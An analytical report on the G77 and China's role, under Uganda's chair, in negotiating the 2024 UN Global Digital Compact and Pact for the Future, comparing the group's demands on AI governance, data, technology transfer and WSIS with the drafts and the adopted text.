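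Technology transfer isn't among the subjects on Surasky's list, although revision 3 still contained "on mutually agreed terms", the phrase the group had called unacceptable in April. If the group did object, the Tunis Agenda is a more likely reason. The group had asked since February for the Compact to build on that agenda, and the co-facilitators had removed a reference to it from the internet governance section. In revision 4 they restored "enhanced cooperation", a term associated with the agenda, according to DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), an analysis by a research group on the internet's naming system. Many internet specialists disliked the term because governments could use it to justify new intergovernmental bodies. Iran had raised enhanced cooperation on 5 April. The change could therefore have answered an objection from the group, or one from Iran or Russia alone.

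Surasky also reported clashes inside the G77 during the talks that followed, without naming the countries or the issues.

### Closed doors

Outsiders could follow little of this. The UN published the zero draft and the first two revisions but not revision 3, which was leaked. From July, only member states took part in the negotiations. Stakeholders got one more consultation, on 22 August, where speakers read two-minute statements.

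More than thirty organisations and individuals, including the Women of Uganda Network, criticised the draft compact on 19 July in the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), hosted by ECNL, a European non-profit law centre. They pointed out that the draft invited civil society to endorse a text that only states had negotiated. They also feared that moving digital policy to New York would make it harder for people and governments from poorer countries to take part.

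The group had asked for a government-led process, and by July it had one. Such a process can still publish its drafts, and the group did not ask for secrecy in any of its statements.

### Late August and early September

The co-facilitators put revision 4 under a silence procedure on 28 August and gave states until 3 p.m. the next day to object, according to *GDC Rev 4 released* (2024), a thread on the same ICANN mailing list. This time the objections came from Russia and from individual members of the group, including India, Eritrea and Iran, Kleinwächter reported in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024). They mainly opposed the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns. The co-facilitators had already softened the passage on shutdowns to allow restrictions on access under national legislation, provided the restrictions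 complied with international law.

Kleinwächter's short summary does not identify which country raised which point, but it places the split where the group's own position was already in tension, between a single global internet and national rules for using it. The group had also kept to general wording on human rights in February, asking for their "protection and promotion", "including the right to development". Guatemala and Iran could both accept that wording, but members had to take sides on a specific rule about shutdowns.

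The group's absence from the August list is weak evidence of its views. So large a group had little chance of agreeing on a joint objection in about a day. Most members may also have been content with the text.

The Pact's co-facilitators put their third revision under a silence procedure from 27 August to 3 September, but UN officials told civil society on 5 September that states had broken the silence (IISD (2024)). IISD does not name those states. In August, several delegations had also objected to 20 paragraphs of the Declaration on Future Generations. The Pact, the Declaration and the Compact therefore all went into September without agreement, and the Compact's co-facilitators turned to bilateral talks.

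### The vote of 22 September

Russia made a last attempt to change the Pact when the summit opened. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, said that delegations had never negotiated the text paragraph by paragraph and that the co-facilitators had favoured Western countries (United Nations, *3rd plenary meeting*, 2024, verbatim record). Russia proposed an amendment stating that the UN should not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State" (United Nations, *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*) and calling for less duplication of work within the UN.

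Vershinin named Belarus and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2024), a German political foundation, adds North Korea, Iran and Syria. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) also adds Venezuela. Every co-sponsor named except Belarus belongs to the G77. Venezuela's role is the least certain, but its ambassador defended the amendment on behalf of Iran, Syria and his own country, and blamed the "arrogant view of certain Western States" for the lack of consensus.

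The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, then moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Such a motion, if it passes, prevents a vote on the proposal itself. Mexico and Cameroon supported it, and the Assembly passed it by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Mwangi and colleagues describe this as a vote on the amendment, but the verbatim record shows that states voted only on the motion. Setting the roll call against the group's membership gives this picture:

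| Vote on the motion | Members of the group |
|---|---|
| In favour | About 90, including Uganda, India, Brazil, South Africa and Bangladesh |
| Against | Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria |
| Abstained | Algeria, Bolivia, Cuba, Iraq, Kiribati, Laos, Malaysia, Maldives, Oman, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka and Thailand, together with China |
| No recorded vote | About 25, including Argentina, Eritrea, Venezuela and Viet Nam |

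About two-thirds of the group voted to drop the amendment and move on to adopting the Pact, and only five members voted against. The divisions did not follow regional lines. Sudan voted against the motion, which was made on behalf of the African Group, and Algeria abstained. Of the countries that chaired the G77 from 2023 to 2025, Uganda voted for the motion, while Cuba and Iraq abstained.

Countries also did not vote as their earlier objections might have suggested. India had broken silence on the Compact in August but voted for the motion. China abstained, but this was evidently not a rejection of the Pact, since two weeks later its ambassador, Fu Cong, called the summit's results "hard won" and said the UN must keep the leading role in AI governance, according to the United Nations' *18th plenary meeting* (2024).

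The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, which still allows a government to dissociate itself from a text. Argentina, a member of the group, did so for very different reasons from Iran's. On 24 September President Javier Milei told the General Assembly that Argentina dissented from the Pact, and attacked the 2030 Agenda as socialist. Since the group had based most of its demands on that agenda, Argentina was further from the common position than the states that had sided with Russia over sovereignty.

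### What the Chair could influence

The July objection is some evidence of effective coordination. The group had four days, including a weekend, to respond to a long and technical draft, and it met the deadline. Uganda was responsible for convening the members and filing the objection. But an objection is easier to assemble than a counter-proposal, because each member can add its own complaint without giving anything up. The April postponement is better evidence of influence, since Uganda asked for something specific and the co-facilitators changed their timetable.

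Uganda deserves less credit for the result on 22 September. The group works by consensus, so it could not have opposed an amendment that several of its own members had sponsored. The African Group acted instead, through a motion presented by Congo, and Uganda voted for the motion as an individual country. Later that day Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, thanked all six co-facilitators on behalf of the whole group (G77's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2024)), although Iran, Syria and Venezuela had just condemned the way the talks were run.

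Members disagreed about human rights, sovereignty and relations with the West, and the Chair had few means of settling such disputes, so it would be unfair to blame Uganda for the split. Ugandan diplomats may have used the private talks in September to help persuade India and others not to press their objections further.

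## How much of what the group asked for was adopted, and what followed?

The Compact that states adopted on 22 September 2024 gave the group much of what it wanted on participation in AI governance and on WSIS, but little on technology transfer. It contains nothing on sanctions or on preferential access to technology.

The table below compares the group's main demands with the adopted text of the Compact. "Weakened" means that states agreed to something on the subject, but less than the group wanted.

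| Demand | Adopted Compact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A leading role for the UN in AI governance | The UN has "an important role to play" | Weakened |
| An equal say for all countries on AI | "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries" | Adopted |
| The Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, which the group called "a good basis" | States will "establish" the first and "initiate" the second | Adopted, with the terms left open |
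| AI capacity building | Help for developing countries to "access, develop, use and govern" AI | Adopted |
| Money for that capacity building | "innovative voluntary financing options" | Weakened |
| International rules on data | A working group, which may recommend "fundamental principles" | Weakened |
| Technology transfer without restrictive qualifiers | "on mutually agreed terms" | Weakened |
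| Preferential access to technology | Nothing | Absent |
| Recognition of unilateral coercive measures as an obstacle | Nothing | Absent |
| A Compact that builds on WSIS | "We remain committed to the outcomes" of WSIS | Adopted |
| Follow-up mainly through existing bodies | WSIS forums and existing UN bodies, plus one high-level review | Adopted |
| Checks on whether technology and money reach developing countries | A general "implementation map" | Absent |

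The group gained less than the number of adopted demands suggests. Most of the demands that states adopted concern who takes part and in which forums, and these required little of developed countries. Even the promise on AI capacity building specifies no donor or amount. Where companies or richer governments would have had to give something up, the group got a weaker text or none.

### "On mutually agreed terms", draft by draft

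In April the group had objected to two qualifiers on technology transfer, "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms". The table shows how many passages on technology transfer each text contains, and how many of those include each qualifier.

| Text | Passages | "Voluntary" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, zero draft, April | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| United Nations, revision 1, May | 3 | 0 | 3 |
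| United Nations, revision 2, June | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| United Nations, revision 3, July | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| United Nations, adopted text, September | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both qualifiers appeared in a single sentence of the zero draft, on laws and policies that support investment and "the voluntary transfer of digital technologies on mutually agreed terms". The other two passages on technology transfer had no conditions. In one, states would have recognised technology transfers as part of digital access, and in the other they would have committed to "promote knowledge-sharing and technology transfer initiatives".

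In revision 1, the first draft after the group's complaint, Eneström and Milambo deleted "voluntary". They also added "on mutually agreed terms" to the two passages that lacked it, including the commitment, so the qualifier the group had called unacceptable when it appeared once now appeared three times. Deleting "voluntary" made little practical difference, because a technology's owner can still refuse the terms. On balance, the new text on technology transfer was worse for the group than the one it had objected to.

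In June's revision 2, the co-facilitators left the three passages unchanged but added a sentence saying that closing digital divides "will require adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". Revision 3 replaced that sentence with a new principle, under which states will "enhance partnerships" to ensure that developing countries get the money, training and technology they need. The technology would again come on mutually agreed terms. The principle is at least a promise to act, whereas the earlier sentence only described a need. But a partnership can include anyone, and the principle puts no particular duty on developed countries.

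States adopted all four passages with the qualifier in place, so revision 4 made no lasting difference. The adopted text does not contain the words "favourable", "concessional" or "preferential", and it does not mention the international technology framework that the leaders proposed at Kampala.

The adopted text also omits the numerical targets that the group had called hard to reach without more help. The zero draft called for 80 percent of women and men to have basic digital skills, and for basic broadband to cost less than 2 percent of the average income of the poorest 40 percent. In the adopted text, states aim instead for "maximum coverage" of basic skills and for prices "accessible to the widest section of the population". A government cannot clearly fail these looser targets, but it also cannot cite a missed number when it asks for help.

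### AI governance

The group had asked for the UN to lead on AI governance, but states adopted weaker wording. Eneström and Milambo first wrote of the UN's "central role" in supporting international AI governance. They changed "central" to "vital" in revision 1, "critical" in revision 2 and "important" in revision 3, and states adopted "important". The group did gain a broader description of what the UN would do. In April the text had the UN only "supporting" AI governance, but by July the UN was to help in "shaping, enabling and supporting" it.

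The group did better on participation. The dialogue in the zero draft was for experts, and the only government officials it mentioned were those from "AI safety institutes or other equivalent offices". Few governments, mostly rich ones, had such an institute in 2024. Revision 1 changed the dialogue to a "contact group" of government experts on AI safety and governance. From revision 2 it was a meeting of member states, and in the adopted text it involves "Governments and all relevant stakeholders". Revision 2 also added "balanced geographic representation" for the Panel, which stayed in the adopted text.

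Both bodies also lost some of their planned functions. Under the zero draft, the Panel would have reported every six months and issued early warnings where necessary. The adopted text includes neither task, though the Panel will still assess risks. The zero draft also had the dialogue work on shared safety frameworks and promote standards for AI safety, but the adopted text sets no agenda for it. States also replaced a general aim of supporting interoperable "safety standards as well as risk management", which was still in revision 2, with one of sharing best practices. In its public statements, the group neither asked for any of these cuts nor defended the safety provisions.

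### Data and money

Revision 1 came closest to the data rules the group wanted. Under it, governments would have begun talks "towards a framework for international data governance" during the Assembly session that opened in September 2024, aiming for consensus by 2030. In revision 2, the co-facilitators allowed the talks to start up to two years later and replaced "framework" with the looser "arrangements". In revision 3, they assigned the subject to a working group under the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body that reviews the follow-up to WSIS.

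States kept the working group in the adopted text. The working group can recommend principles for data governance and consider "sharing the benefits of data", which suits the G77, but it has no mandate to negotiate rules. States also agreed that data should flow across borders "with trust" and in line with applicable legal frameworks, but they left out the G77's word "orderly".

The money for AI went through a similar decline, followed by a small recovery:

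- **Zero draft and revision 1:** a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies, with 100 million dollars at its launch in 2025, from voluntary contributions.
- **Revision 2:** a fund for AI alone, with no amount.
- **Revision 3:** no fund, only an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options".
- **Adopted text:** a request for "innovative voluntary financing options" that take into account the High-level Advisory Body's recommendations on a global AI fund.

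The final version leaves open the possibility of a fund but does not create one. States also sought investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", whereas the Kampala leaders had wanted developed countries to pay. The group's public statements do not show how hard it pushed for the 100 million dollars.

### WSIS and the internet

The group's clearest success was on WSIS. Under the zero draft, states would have asked the 2025 WSIS review to consider adapting its action lines to the Compact, which would have made the older agreement follow the newer one. Eneström and Milambo dropped this request in revision 1 and named the Geneva and Tunis texts in full. In the adopted text, states also reaffirm that internet governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis outcomes, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation".

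Internet shutdowns had divided the group's members in August. In the adopted sentence, states commit to "refrain from Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access". Up to revision 3, the sentence also required any restrictions to be lawful, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. The final version omits that test, as well as the allowance for national legislation that the co-facilitators had tried in revision 4. Supporters of an open internet kept the commitment, and governments that restrict access avoided the detailed test, although they still have general obligations under human rights law.

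### Did the group cause these changes?

The group didn't necessarily cause every change that matched its demands. For example, the principle that inclusion requires "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power" first appeared in revision 1. The group had attacked technological monopolies at Kampala and again in February, but at the last meeting before that draft, the European Union raised the subject and the group did not.

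The same draft gained a reference to the effects of emerging technologies on jobs, which the group and ASEAN had both requested in April.

The deletion of "voluntary" is a stronger case. The group had publicly singled out the word, the United States wanted it, and it was gone from the next draft. But the co-facilitators may have preferred "on mutually agreed terms" by itself because it was already in the General Assembly's March resolution on AI. Another plausible success is the phrase "full and equal participation of all countries", which appeared in May after the group had been asking for equal participation since February. There is less evidence for later changes because the group published no further statement on the drafts.

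### What Uganda and the ministers said

Prime Minister Nabbanja gave two speeches for the group on 22 September. In the plenary, according to the Group of 77, she welcomed an agreement to start "an Annual Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance" and an "inclusive process towards international data governance arrangements". This credited the Compact with more than it contained on two of the group's own subjects. In the text adopted that day, the Dialogue was no longer annual and the data process had become a working group. Both phrases closely follow the June draft (revision 2), which her speechwriters had probably used. She did not mention the Scientific Panel.

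She also regretted that the Pact "falls short" on the means of implementation that developed countries should provide, including technology transfer. She made this complaint in a passage about climate change and did not extend it to the Compact, though it would have applied equally well.

In her other speech, at a discussion on global governance, Nabbanja said the Pact and its annexes offered opportunities "albeit their shortcomings", according to the Group of 77. She did not list the shortcomings. She called for the immediate elimination of unilateral coercive measures but did not mention AI or data governance.

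The group's foreign ministers met on 27 September, five days after the Compact's adoption. Yet in paragraph 61 of the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), they "looked forward to the development of a global digital compact". This looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, and there are others. In paragraph 151, for example, the ministers called for action at a climate conference that had ended the previous December. Somebody had updated the text for the Summit of the Future, though, because in paragraph 182 the ministers welcomed "the convening" of the summit and gave its dates. They did not welcome the Pact itself. That may have been as much as they could agree on, since Argentina dissented and several other members were openly critical of the negotiations.

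The declaration is more useful as a record of what the group still wanted. Most of its digital content is in paragraphs 54 to 61:

- **AI:** the ministers welcomed the China-led resolution on capacity building and did not mention the US-led one. They asked developed countries in particular for more investment and "long term financial support". They also wanted developing countries to take part in making decisions and norms on AI, with the UN "at its center".
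- **Data:** they called for "a fair and equitable global framework for data governance", covering cross-border flows and a share of the benefits for developing countries. This is close to what revision 1 had offered and well beyond a working group.
- **Digital public goods:** they wanted protection for these from "unfair practices and monopolies", much as the group had in February.

Elsewhere the ministers asked for technology transfer "on concessional and preferential terms" (paragraph 136), joint research on AI among developing countries (paragraph 81), and competition, tax and technology transfer rules that would help those countries build digital industries (paragraph 64). They again rejected sanctions, at length. They evidently did not think the Compact had settled these subjects. They did not mention the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, the two new UN processes in which the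 group could now argue for its positions on AI.

Ayebare gave a more favourable verdict in his handover speech in January 2025, listing eight results that he credited to the group. The Pact and the Compact came last, in one sentence that described them as agreement on "actions of critical importance to the group's priorities" but named none of those actions. The order was not simply chronological, since he put the September summit after the November climate conference. Digital cooperation had also come last among Museveni's pledges at Kampala, so its place may reflect Uganda's initial priorities more than disappointment at the result.

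### After Uganda's year

Ayebare said the group's business for 2025 included two digital negotiations, one on the twenty-year review of WSIS and the other on the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue. In the Compact, states had left almost everything about these two AI bodies to the talks on their terms, including the Panel's size and how its members would be chosen. They had also agreed that one co-facilitator of those talks should come from a developed country and one from a developing country.

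Spain and Costa Rica took on that role, and Iraq chaired the group during the talks. The General Assembly adopted the terms on 26 August 2025. The Panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and its reports are to inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. These dates restored some of the regular schedule that Nabbanja had announced prematurely.

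These terms come closer to meeting the group's demand for participation than its demand for UN leadership. Every government can join the Dialogue, but neither body can make rules for AI or require anyone to share technology.

Two further dates in the Compact give the group another chance to raise what it did not get in 2024. States encouraged the data working group to report to the General Assembly no later than the session that ends in September 2027. They will hold a high-level review of the whole Compact during the following session.
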